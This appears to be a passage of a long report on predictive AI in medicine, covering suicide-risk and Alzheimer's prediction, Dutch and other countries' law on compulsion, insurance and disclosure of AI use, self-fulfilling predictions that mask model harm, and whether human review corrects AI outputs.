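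Mental health law comes closer, because it openly relies on forecasts. The convention allows treatment without consent for a serious mental disorder if the person's health is likely to suffer serious harm otherwise. Under the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, in force since 2020, a considerable risk of serious harm can justify compulsory care, but the risk must come from behavior caused by a disorder the person already has. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights similarly required objective medical evidence of a true mental disorder before a state may detain someone as of unsound mind. These rules allow a court to act on a forecast of what an existing disorder will lead to, but not on a forecast that the person will develop one.

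Of these exceptions, only infectious disease applies to people who are well. During an Ebola outbreak, health authorities may quarantine a healthy person for 21 days after contact with a patient, although most contacts never fall ill. So a high rate of false alarms does not by itself rule out compulsion. Quarantine is easier to justify because it protects other people and ends when the danger has passed. Even so, in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden had violated the right to liberty of a man with HIV by confining him to a hospital, because the authorities had not shown that this was a last resort.

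A driver who develops dementia can endanger others, even though the disease isn't contagious. Dutch drivers aged 75 or over must have a medical examination to renew their licenses. This rule uses age as a crude predictor of unfitness, but it requires only a check and doesn't take anyone's license away in advance. A high dementia score might justify an earlier check on the same grounds, but it would hardly justify an immediate driving ban.

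The Oviedo Convention permits legal restrictions on its rights when they are necessary for public safety, crime prevention, public health or the rights of others. It does not list saving public money, which a government could also give as a reason for acting early.

### Suicide risk prediction

Suicide is the hardest case for the ordinary rule because the harm is death, it may be only days away, and the law already permits detention. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (McKernan, Clayton and Walsh, 2018) discusses software that uses medical records to estimate who is likely to attempt suicide. A high score could lead to anything from a safety check to a formal assessment. If the software also received data from a wearable device, it might alert a clinician, the patient, a relative or the police. The most extreme outcome is a stay in a psychiatric hospital against the patient's will.

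The programs in use start with much gentler steps. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program identifies the 0.1 percent of patients with the highest estimated risk. A clinician then reviews each veteran's care and contacts the veteran. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Walsh and other colleagues tested an alert suggesting that doctors in neurology clinics ask certain patients about suicide. Their randomized trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), found that doctors decided to ask in 42 percent of visits when the alert interrupted their work and in 4 percent when it only appeared in the patient's chart.

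A patient would be detained, if at all, after a clinician had talked to them, but the score can influence that conversation. Clinicians often call a risk imminent when a patient has the intention, a plan and the means to commit suicide. The software may have no data on any of these. McKernan and her colleagues report that in their own models, a mention of melatonin, a common sleep aid, was a strong risk factor, even in patients with no recorded sleep disorder. A mention of melatonin is a sensible reason to ask how someone is sleeping, but it is not evidence that they plan to kill themselves.

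#### How often the flags are right

The 2018 paper cites models with a precision (also called positive predictive value) of over 80 percent, with the warning that this figure comes from case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many patients with and without a suicide attempt to include. As with the dementia tests, the share of correct flags drops when the outcome is rare. In a health system where 200 of 100,000 patients will attempt suicide, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent would flag 180 of them and 9,980 patients who will not, so fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct.

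In later studies, the share of flagged patients for whom the prediction came true was closer to 2 percent than to 80. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (2021) followed Walsh and colleagues' own model in daily use at Vanderbilt. In the group with the highest scores, staff would have had to screen 271 people to find one who went on to attempt suicide within 30 days. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies. Among people classified as high risk, about 6 percent later died by suicide, and fewer than 20 percent returned for treatment after harming themselves. Many of those studies covered people already at unusually high risk and followed them for longer than a month.

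Under the formula for a patient's own threshold, a 6 percent chance of suicide justifies acting only if the benefit to someone who would otherwise die is at least 16 times the harm to someone who would not. A phone call easily meets this condition, since it takes a few minutes and perhaps causes some embarrassment. A person who is detained can lose a job, custody of a child, or any willingness to confide in a doctor again. Detention also has a limited benefit, because a hospital stay prevents only some of the suicides that would have happened.

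Involuntary hospitalization may cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Some doctors commit patients far more readily than others, and which doctor a person sees is partly a matter of chance, so the study could compare similar people who were and were not hospitalized. Among those about whom doctors might disagree, hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The result does not apply to people whom any doctor would hospitalize, but someone whose only sign of danger was a computer score would probably be a case on which doctors might disagree.

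#### For and against acting on the score

The best argument for programs that predict suicide risk is that people hide suicidal thoughts and many clinicians never ask about them. Software can pick out patients whom nobody was worried about. An evaluation of REACH VET found more completed appointments and fewer recorded suicide attempts among the veterans the program selected, but no clear fall in deaths.

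A supporter could also argue that psychiatrists already commit people based on their own forecasts, which are not very accurate either, so a better forecast shouldn't count for less because it comes from software. One answer is that the psychiatrist's examination is more than a forecast. The patient can explain a misunderstanding, and a judge can later ask the psychiatrist for reasons. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) requires clear and convincing evidence for long-term commitment. The state has to prove that the person is dangerous, not that a suicide will happen, and commitment laws don't set a percentage that counts as dangerous. A score could therefore become part of the evidence, but it would be very weak evidence alone.

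Fear of liability could lead doctors to give the score more weight than it deserves. McKernan and colleagues suggest that if AI predictions become reliable, the law might treat a flagged suicide risk as foreseeable. A doctor might then commit a patient whose need for commitment is doubtful, mainly to protect herself legally.

The programs could also drive patients away from care. Some of the software uses psychiatric notes, and a patient who knows this may stop telling her psychiatrist the truth. McKernan and her colleagues want hospitals to tell patients that the models can be wrong, that they use sensitive records, and that they may set off an intervention without any action by a clinician. Patients who are able to decide should be able to opt out, even if this complicates the system, and their consent should expire after a year. People determined to die might be the first to opt out, but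 they would still have the ordinary protection of a clinician who asks how they are, and a few might keep coming only because they could opt out.

At these error rates, a high score is a good reason for someone to call the patient, but it is not enough to justify detaining a patient who shows no other sign of danger.

### Predicted Alzheimer's disease

Hanna's case is easier in almost every respect. Nobody expects her to die soon, and there is time to ask her about each step.

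#### Permission to offer the test

In the Netherlands, the government may have to approve such a program before Hanna gets an invitation. The Population Screening Act covers medical examinations offered to the whole population, or a group within it, to find a disease or a risk factor. The organizer needs a license from the health minister if the test uses ionizing radiation or looks for cancer or a serious disease that can't be treated or prevented. The minister must refuse the license if the program is scientifically unsound, conflicts with the rules of medical practice, or has risks that outweigh its benefits for the participants. Screening for an untreatable disease also requires special circumstances.

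An MRI scan uses no ionizing radiation, so the question would be whether anyone can treat or prevent Alzheimer's. Exercise, hearing aids and lower blood pressure may reduce the risk of dementia somewhat, but a doctor can't offer Hanna anything that will reliably keep her well. The answer might change if a drug were shown to delay symptoms in people who don't yet have them. The law applies to offers, so it may not cover a citizen who asks for a scan herself, as some would in the Utrecht scenario. It is also unclear whether using software to search old records counts as a medical examination.

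A license protects people from a bad offer, and does not oblige anyone to accept a good one.

#### Hearing the result

The benefit to Hanna of knowing depends on what she can do about it. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions of heart disease and psychosis. A high heart disease score from QRISK3 leads to effective preventive treatment. An accurate prediction of psychosis might help with communication or planning, but it would have limited preventive value because there are few effective ways to prevent the illness. Alzheimer's is more like psychosis in this respect. Hanna could still choose someone to manage her money later, or take the trip she had been putting off.

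Evidence about whether learning of a predicted disease harms patients comes mainly from genetics. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green et al., 2009) studied 162 adults who each had a parent with the disease. Over the following year, those who were told whether they carried a gene variant that raises the risk were, on average, no more anxious or depressed than those who were not told. But all of them had volunteered for a study in which they might find out, so the result doesn't show how patients react to a prediction they didn't ask for.

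Knowing about a risk can also affect the abilities people are worried about. *Effect of Knowledge of APOE Genotype on Subjective and Objective Memory Performance in Healthy Older Adults* (Lineweaver et al., 2014) compared carriers who knew about their APOE variant with carriers who did not. Those who knew rated their memory lower and did worse on a memory test. A false alarm in a screening program could therefore produce some of the evidence that seems to confirm it.

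Dutch law gives Hanna a right not to know. Under Article 449, a care provider may not give information to a patient who has said she doesn't want it, unless the harm that could result for her or others outweighs her interest in not knowing. A predicted disease will rarely meet this condition. A surgeon whose hands might soon become unsafe could be an exception, but in most cases nobody is harmed if Hanna remains uninformed for another year.

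Under the previous article, a doctor who fears that the truth would harm a patient may withhold it only after consulting another care provider, and must tell the patient once the danger has passed, according to the text from EDS Fonds. If the patient's interests require it, the doctor must inform someone else in the meantime.

The right not to know is useful only if somebody mentions it before the test. It is also hard to respect while acting on the prediction. A program that invites only high scorers to a memory clinic reveals their result by inviting them, and people who know that it calls everyone at high risk can infer their result from not being called. To respect the wish not to know, a program would have to leave the person out of the prediction or store the score where nobody acts on it.

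#### Moving into care

No Dutch authority could make Hanna move to a care home because of her score. A separate law on compulsory care has applied to people with dementia since 2020. A court can authorize admission against a person's will only if the person's condition causes behavior that leads to serious harm or a considerable risk of it, and nothing less drastic would help. Hanna doesn't have dementia, and her behavior harms no one. No one could sell her house for her either. A judge can appoint an administrator for people whose condition prevents them from managing their property, but Hanna manages hers.

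Parliament could try to change this. Dutch courts may not strike down an act of parliament for violating the constitution, but they must set it aside if it conflicts with a binding treaty such as the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention lists the permitted grounds for detention, and *Winterwerp* requires an actual disorder. If the government let residents come and go freely so that living there did not count as detention, it would still be interfering with Hanna's right to respect for her own home. The convention allows such interference to protect health or the country's economic well-being, but only when it is necessary and proportionate. A government could hardly show this if most of the people it moved would never have become ill.

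Patients are more likely to be pressured to act on a prediction than ordered to. A city might refuse to pay for a stairlift because Hanna had known for years that she would need to move, or a housing association might offer an apartment with nursing care only to people who accept within a month of their result. Both could do this without a law forcing her to do anything, and she would be worse off for having heard a prediction she never asked for.

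### What insurers may ask and use

The participants in Utrecht worried that insurers would raise premiums or refuse coverage. Whether insurers can do this depends on the country and the type of insurance.

| | Health insurance | Life, disability and long-term care insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | Must accept everyone for the basic package, at the same premium for the same policy | Insurers may ask about health, but may not demand certain predictive tests |
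| **United States** | Most plans may not refuse people or charge them more because of their health | Insurers in most states may ask about health and use the answers |
| **United Kingdom** | NHS care does not depend on insurance; private insurers may exclude conditions | Insurers may ask about health, but have agreed not to use most predictive genetic results |

The fear about basic health insurance is therefore largely unfounded in the Netherlands, as long as the present system lasts. Different rules apply to life and disability insurance, where the Dutch Medical Examinations Act prohibits insurers from requiring a test specifically for the risk of a serious disease that nobody can cure or prevent. This wording isn't limited to genetic tests, so it should also cover an AI prediction of Alzheimer's. Another provision limits questions about hereditary diseases and earlier genetic tests for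 policies below a certain amount, but it may not help someone like Hanna, whose existing result comes from a scan.

American laws written for genetic tests have the same gap. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers health insurers and employers, but not life, disability or long-term care insurers. It defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. A brain scan does not meet this definition, and neither does a blood test for p-tau217, which measures a protein but detects none of those things. The act does count family history as genetic information, so it could cover some of the data behind a score based on medical records without covering the score itself. Florida extended its own protection to life and long-term care insurance in 2020, but that protection also concerns genetic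 information.

A 2018 code agreed between the British government and the Association of British Insurers allows insurers to ask for the result of a predictive genetic test only for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance of more than £500,000. The code does not cover scans. Suppose a DNA test puts one applicant's risk of dementia at 40 percent, and an AI analysis of an MRI puts another's at the same level. The insurer must ignore the first result but may ask about the second. The Oviedo Convention's ban on discrimination and its limits on predictive tests also apply only to genetics.

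This difference is hard to defend from the patient's point of view, because neither applicant chose the risk or can do much about it. But insurers have a reasonable objection to extending the protection. People who learn that they are likely to need care may buy more insurance, and the company cannot charge them more for that risk. *Genetic Testing for Alzheimer's Disease and Its Impact on Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (Zick et al., 2005) found that people who learned they had the high-risk variant were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as people who received no result. If many such people bought more coverage, premiums would rise for everyone else. A limit on the insured amount, like the British and Dutch ones, lets people buy ordinary coverage while making it harder to profit from an undisclosed test result.

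Insurance also makes the right not to know more valuable. Applicants have to answer an insurer's questions truthfully, but they can't disclose a prediction they have never heard. Once Hanna has read the message in her patient record, she can no longer truthfully tell an insurer that no test has ever found anything. She might pay a higher premium for the rest of her life because of a score calculated without her consent.

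### Whether patients must be told that AI was used

Hanna didn't know that software had analyzed her scan. Writers on medical ethics disagree about whether this alone wronged her.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that doctors should have to tell patients when AI goes beyond being a background tool and takes a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The argument builds on *Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 American case under which doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision. Courts already care about who makes a medical judgment, for example when one surgeon replaces another, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Rodriguez thinks the same should apply to AI. Doctors would not have to explain how the software works, and patients would not gain a veto over the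 AI or a right to a process without it.

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that clinicians have no ethical duty to tell patients they use it. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who points out that doctors also rely on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients. Nobody expects doctors to list these influences, so on this argument they need not disclose their use of software either.

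Hatherley rejects a possible argument for disclosure, that many patients would change their minds if they knew about the AI. Researchers have found that people distrust algorithms, but not that they distrust doctors who use them. Hatherley also argues that it is irrational to distrust an algorithm that performs better than people, so a reasonable patient would not do so. Hatherley adds that preferences alone can't create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but this would not oblige doctors to reveal their sexuality.

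The homophobia example shows that a preference needs a good reason, and some patients have one. A woman with black skin has good reason to ask whether software assessed her mole, because there is little evidence on DERM's accuracy for darker skin. Piet would give up his house only at a risk of 50 percent, so he also has good reason to ask whether a program used a threshold of 25 percent.

Hatherley discusses such thresholds and grants that software can have built-in values that a patient doesn't share. He replies that the same is true of textbooks and doctors, and that the problem is small as long as the doctor knows about these values and discusses the options with the patient. If a system is biased or unreliable, he would rather have hospitals fix it or stop using it than warn patients about it. He fears that hospitals could use disclosure as an excuse, claiming they had done their duty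 because the patient knew.

This last concern is well founded, as Hanna's consent form shows. Its vague line about digital analysis protects the program but gives her no information. But Hatherley explicitly assumes that the software only supports a clinician who makes the decision. Unlike a textbook, software can clear a mammogram or book an appointment. Once a result takes effect by itself, or a hospital forbids its doctors to depart from it, the software resembles the substitute surgeon in Rodriguez's argument more than the half-remembered lecture. The case for telling the patient therefore grows stronger as the doctor's freedom to decide shrinks.

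#### Italy's duty to inform

Since September 2025, Texas has required health care practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. The EU's AI Act has a narrower requirement. Santangelo and colleagues note that since August 2026 it has required disclosure when a person interacts directly with an AI system. This covers a chatbot that answers a patient's questions, but not software that analyzes the patient's scan.

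Italy went further with Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 7 gives people a right to be informed about the use of AI in their health care, but doesn't say when, by whom or in how much detail. Santangelo and colleagues read it as a duty to tell patients whenever AI plays a part in their care. *Hi-Tech Healthcare*, a newspaper account in Il Sole 24 Ore, describes a stricter requirement for specific written or digital consent to AI, under Article 7 and the law's rules for professionals.

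The wording of Article 7 supports a duty to inform better than a duty to obtain consent. If Hanna lived in Italy, her hospital would have to tell her about the software, but it is less certain that the hospital would need her separate consent. Under another article, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. A hospital could cite this to argue for a narrow reading of Article 7, though Article 7 would then add very little. A decree in force since October 23, 2026 adapts Italian law to the AI Act and covers inspections, penalties and training, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026).

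Article 7 also describes AI as a support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and leaves the decision to doctors in every case. The national AI platform planned under the law would likewise give health professionals "non-binding" suggestions. If an Italian hospital told Hanna about the software and then ordered its doctors to follow the score, it would break the rule that doctors decide, even though it had respected her right to be informed.

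## How acting on predictions can hide their errors

A hospital that orders its doctors to follow a score usually checks the score's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what later happened to the patients. But once doctors treat patients differently because of their scores, the predictions affect the outcomes used to check them.

Acting on a prediction can make it come true (a self-fulfilling prediction) or make it fail (a self-defeating prediction). Self-fulfilling predictions can make a harmful model look accurate, and self-defeating ones can make a useful model look poor.

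The problem is smaller when another test can soon check the prediction. If software flags a mammogram, a biopsy can show whether there is a cancer, whatever the score was. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics in Edinburgh, makes a similar point about diagnosis in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025). He adds that the NHS did not yet make much use of models that predict patients' outcomes.

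### An accurate model that harms patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can predict outcomes accurately, harm patients when doctors use it to choose treatment, and still look accurate afterwards. In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy.

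But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumors, and in the example it does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients. Those with fast-growing tumors die even sooner than before, which widens the gap between the two groups and makes the model look better at telling them apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group does worse when the model guides treatment than it did under the old practice. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it. Their proof covers a simple case in which the model sorts patients by a single yes-or-no feature, the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the new rule treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. In this case, if the hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good outlook and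 the treatment lowers nobody's chance of survival, the AUC cannot fall.

### Twenty more deaths and a higher AUC

In an invented example, a hospital treats 200 patients with the same disease. In group A, 40 of 100 survive, and in group B, 70 of 100. A model trained on their records correctly predicts 40 percent survival for group A and 70 percent for group B. The hospital then withholds treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50 percent. Among the next 200 patients, only 20 in group A survive.

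| | Everyone treated | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Survivors in group A** | 40 | 20 |
| **Survivors in group B** | 70 | 70 |
| **Total deaths** | 90 | 110 |
| **Survivors who had the higher score** | 70 of 110 (64%) | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| **Deaths among people with the lower score** | 60 of 90 (67%) | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| **AUC** | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two percentages are the model's sensitivity and specificity for survival. When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, according to a proof in the 2023 preprint of the same paper. A manager who looked only at the AUC would think the model had improved, even though twenty more people have died. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when the treatment's effect was not extreme.

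The hospital mistakenly used the model's prediction of how many patients would survive with treatment to judge how much treatment would help. It needed to know how many more would survive with treatment than without it.

The same thing can happen when less is at stake. Ewen Harrison, an Edinburgh professor of surgery, gave the Science Media Centre the example of software that predicts recovery after a knee replacement. If a hospital gives intensive rehabilitation only to people with good predictions, the others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as predicted.

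### What calibration can reveal

A calibration check would have caught the problem in group A, where the model predicted 40 percent survival and only 20 percent survived. The change in a group's outcomes depends on two things:

new rate − old rate = (new share treated − old share treated) × effect of treatment

For group A, this is (0 − 1) × 20 percentage points, or a drop of 20 points. A model that was well calibrated before the hospital used it will remain well calibrated only if this product is zero in every group, which means that in each group either treatment stays the same or treatment has no effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its use is not useful for treatment decisions.

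That is slightly too strong, because the calculation covers only the outcome the model predicts. If radiotherapy doesn't prolong life for people with slow-growing tumors, stopping it would spare them the side effects without changing their survival or the model's calibration.

A calibration check also doesn't show why a model is poorly calibrated. The hospital might conclude that this year's patients were sicker and retrain the model on the new results. The retrained model would predict 20 percent survival for group A, and 20 percent would survive, so it would pass both the AUC and calibration checks. The extra deaths would look like the normal course of the disease.

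*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs. In its example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a zero percent chance for similar patients. Even if ECMO improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

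### When prevention works

A warning is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts, which would make the prediction wrong. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) suggests reading such a warning as an estimate of the risk a person would face if nobody used the model. The hospital, however, only sees what happens when people do use it.

Suppose a model flags 100 people, of whom 40 will fall ill without treatment, and clears another 100, of whom 10 will. Its AUC is 0.70. The hospital gives everyone flagged a drug that prevents 30 of the 40 cases. Now 10 people in each group fall ill, and the AUC drops to 0.50, no better than guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would stop using it, even though treating the people it flagged had prevented 30 illnesses.

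Of the 100 people who took the drug, 90 stayed well. The drug protected 30 of them and the other 60 were false alarms, but nobody can tell which are which. Ninety would also have stayed well if the drug were useless and only 10 of those flagged had been at risk. In the Utrecht scenario, someone with a clear mind after ten years in an Alzheimer's home might have been helped by its training program, or might never have needed to move there.

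Retraining makes this dangerous, because a model trained on these results would give both groups a risk of 10 percent. If the hospital then stopped giving the drug, 40 people in the first group would again fall ill. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, warn that a new version of QRISK3, a calculator of heart disease risk, would underestimate risk if researchers trained it on patients who took statins because of their scores.

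Treatment can hide the value of a warning sign even without AI. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) compared how well hemoglobin and age predicted death within 24 hours, using data from King's College Hospital in London. Hemoglobin did no better than chance, while age did far better. Low hemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat, unlike age. Logan Ellis and colleagues ask whether a doctor called to an anemic patient should see the oldest person on the ward instead. Their comparison was deliberately simple, and it can't show how much of hemoglobin's poor result was due to successful treatment.

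### What overrides can show

If a rule is only advisory, some doctors will treat patients the model would exclude, or hold off on treating patients it flagged. These cases let the hospital see some of what happens when doctors don't follow the model, and a binding rule eliminates them. If doctors had gone on treating 10 of the 100 people in group A, about 4 of the 10 would have survived instead of 2. A difference of two people in one year proves nothing, but over several years it might make someone suspect an error.

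Intensive care doctors already face this problem with their own predictions. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Doctors expect him to have severe brain damage, so they and his family agree to stop life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 patients in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts thought that 913 of those 1,431 patients might have recovered, but no one can test that opinion now that the patients have died.

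In *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, doctors continued life support for some patients despite a poor prognosis, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries. This is some evidence that the hospital's predictions were right, and it exists only because the doctors didn't always act on them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* would imply that when such a prediction is right, withdrawing life support changes how the patient dies but not whether they die. Doctors who always withdraw it, however, cannot tell whether the patient would have died anyway.

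Overrides are still a poor substitute for an experiment. A doctor who treats 10 people against the model's advice will probably pick those who look strongest, who might have done better even without treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that people who received a risk score but no treatment are not an adequate comparison group, even if the hospital has recorded who received which treatment.

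A model could also give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. The paper proposes looking for cases in which doctors treated a patient despite a prediction of a poor outcome, but a strictly binding rule would prevent such cases.

### Randomizing who gets a score

The best way to find out whether a model helps is to run a randomized trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the model and then compare how all the patients fare. In the invented example, 110 of 200 patients would survive without the rule and 90 of 200 with it.

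Trials of simpler alerts show why this is worth doing. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes one with 19,116 patients at an American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the nurse manager didn't improve outcomes. Logan Ellis and colleagues report two trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. In both trials, doctors changed what they did, but patients did no better. At the non-teaching hospitals in the first trial, 15.6 percent of patients died with the alerts, compared with 8.6 percent without them. This result doesn't demonstrate a self-fulfilling prediction, because it comes from only some of the hospitals and the alerts concerned an existing injury.

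Trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The number of patients needed also grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning high and low predictions at random before a model is in use, to see whether the predictions alone change outcomes. If s is the sum of the outcome rates in the two groups and d is the difference between them, the minimum number of people per group is roughly

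3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²).

This gives 40 people per group to detect a fall in survival from 40 to 20 percent, and about 6,600 per group to detect a fall in illness from 10 to 9 percent. These are minimums, and researchers would need about twice as many people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Giving doctors random predictions would also mislead them about real patients, which is much harder to defend than giving them no prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that such tests may be unethical or too expensive in health care.

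Chislett and colleagues prefer hold-out sets, which are groups of patients whose doctors don't see a score. These patients can have all the same treatments. Researchers can retrain the model on their records, which show what happens under ordinary care. Picking patients at random gives the most representative group, but those patients won't have consented. Picking whole hospitals or regions lets each doctor treat all patients alike, though care then differs between places. Volunteers have consented but tend not to be typical.

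In Britain, doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a risk score. Chislett and colleagues think that withholding one may require it, because this is done mainly to benefit other people. If withholding the score could cause serious harm, even consent might not justify it. But this concern assumes that the score helps. In the survival example, the hold-out patients would be better off, because their doctors would go on treating them. The best argument for a trial is that nobody knows beforehand which group will be better off.

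A health service that can't introduce a program everywhere at once could at least choose the order at random, as the American hospitals did with default palliative care consultations. It has to plan this before the score reaches everyone. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, for example, describes a score built from the records of about 4.8 million Scottish residents for use across the country.

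### Monitoring patients instead of accuracy

Without a trial, a hospital can count deaths and illnesses in each group before and after it adopts a model. In group A, deaths would rise from 60 to 80. But other things that affect these counts also change, such as the drugs available or how sick the patients are. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, many studies of models in use rely on such before-and-after comparisons. It names the trial of Concern, the warning program based on nurses' checks, as one of only a handful of more rigorous studies.

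Accuracy can offer a clue if the hospital knows what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in the AUC would mean under the assumptions of their proof:

| Old practice | New rule | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
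| Treat everyone | Treat only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

They offer this as a way to look for harm after a hospital has adopted a model without proper testing, and don't recommend it for new models. They also criticize American and European regulators, whose guidance on monitoring mostly concerns predictive performance.

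One advantage of a fixed threshold is that patients just above and just below it are nearly alike. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this similarity to evaluate a program at Stanford Hospital. Software scored patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a score reached 65, it alerted the nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and go through a checklist but didn't have to order any particular treatment.

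The study compared 963 patients whose highest scores were within 7 points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert reduced emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). It had no clear effect on deaths, with estimates ranging from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6. Staff who had seen the alert helped decide on calls and transfers, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that patients were healthier. The study provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold. Frequent overrides would have made the comparison less clear.

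The measured effect of this real deployment was a benefit. No published study appears to have measured a self-fulfilling harm from an AI model in use, and van Amsterdam and colleagues' own results come from proofs and simulations, without patient data.

### Predicting what treatment would change

Researchers can also build a model that estimates each patient's outcome with and without treatment. For group A, it would predict 40 percent survival with treatment and 20 percent without, so a sensible hospital would not choose to leave these patients untreated. Such a model could also estimate how much a memory clinic might lower Hanna's risk of Alzheimer's, which would be more useful to her than the risk alone.

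Balcarcel and colleagues say that these models ideally need data from randomized trials. Ordinary records are enough only if they include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome, which is hard to verify. For example, a doctor may have withheld a drug because the patient looked frail, without writing that down. In the survival example, the old records would not help because the hospital had treated everyone. Before a model could estimate the treatment's effect, doctors would have to leave some patients untreated or get records from a hospital that already had.

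## Whether human review corrects the AI

The Utrecht researchers suggest human intervention as a remedy for binding predictions, but this works only if the person who intervenes can recognize a wrong result and change it. A hospital can have a doctor sign every AI result without ensuring that the doctor can do either.

### What a reviewer needs

Piet's risk score of 31 percent is above his program's threshold of 25 percent. Suppose a doctor must confirm the result before the program acts on it. If her screen shows only the score and the threshold, she can confirm only that 31 is more than 25. To find an error, she needs the brain scan and the records that produced the score. She also needs facts the software didn't have, for example that Piet had a fever on the day of his memory test.

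Human review can correct the AI only if the reviewer has time to read the relevant material and the training to understand it. Many family doctors, for example, can't interpret a brain scan. The reviewer must also be allowed to change the result herself, unlike a nurse in Sacramento who said she needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. Employers must not penalize reviewers for changing results, as an insurer's subsidiary allegedly did when staff departed from its forecasts. Failing any one of these conditions is enough to defeat the review. Even a specialist with full authority will probably approve nearly everything if she has only 20 seconds per case.

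The power to reject a result may not be enough if the software goes on making decisions about the same patient. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases, most of them real hospital admissions, to AI systems that had to choose tests and treatments as new information came in. The researchers then tested different kinds of feedback at 150 points where a system had made its first error. The systems fixed 25 percent of the errors when told only that the decision was not accepted and that they should reconsider, compared with 74 percent when the researchers explained the problem and the right action.

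But a new and potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30 percent of the explained corrections, compared with 20 percent of the rejections without an explanation. Some of the systems seem to have kept applying the correction after the patient's condition had changed. Because the feedback went to software, the experiment can't show whether doctors would have noticed the errors. It does suggest that reviewers need a way to explain corrections as well as reject decisions, and that they have to keep monitoring the system after they intervene.

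### Three ways to combine a doctor and the software

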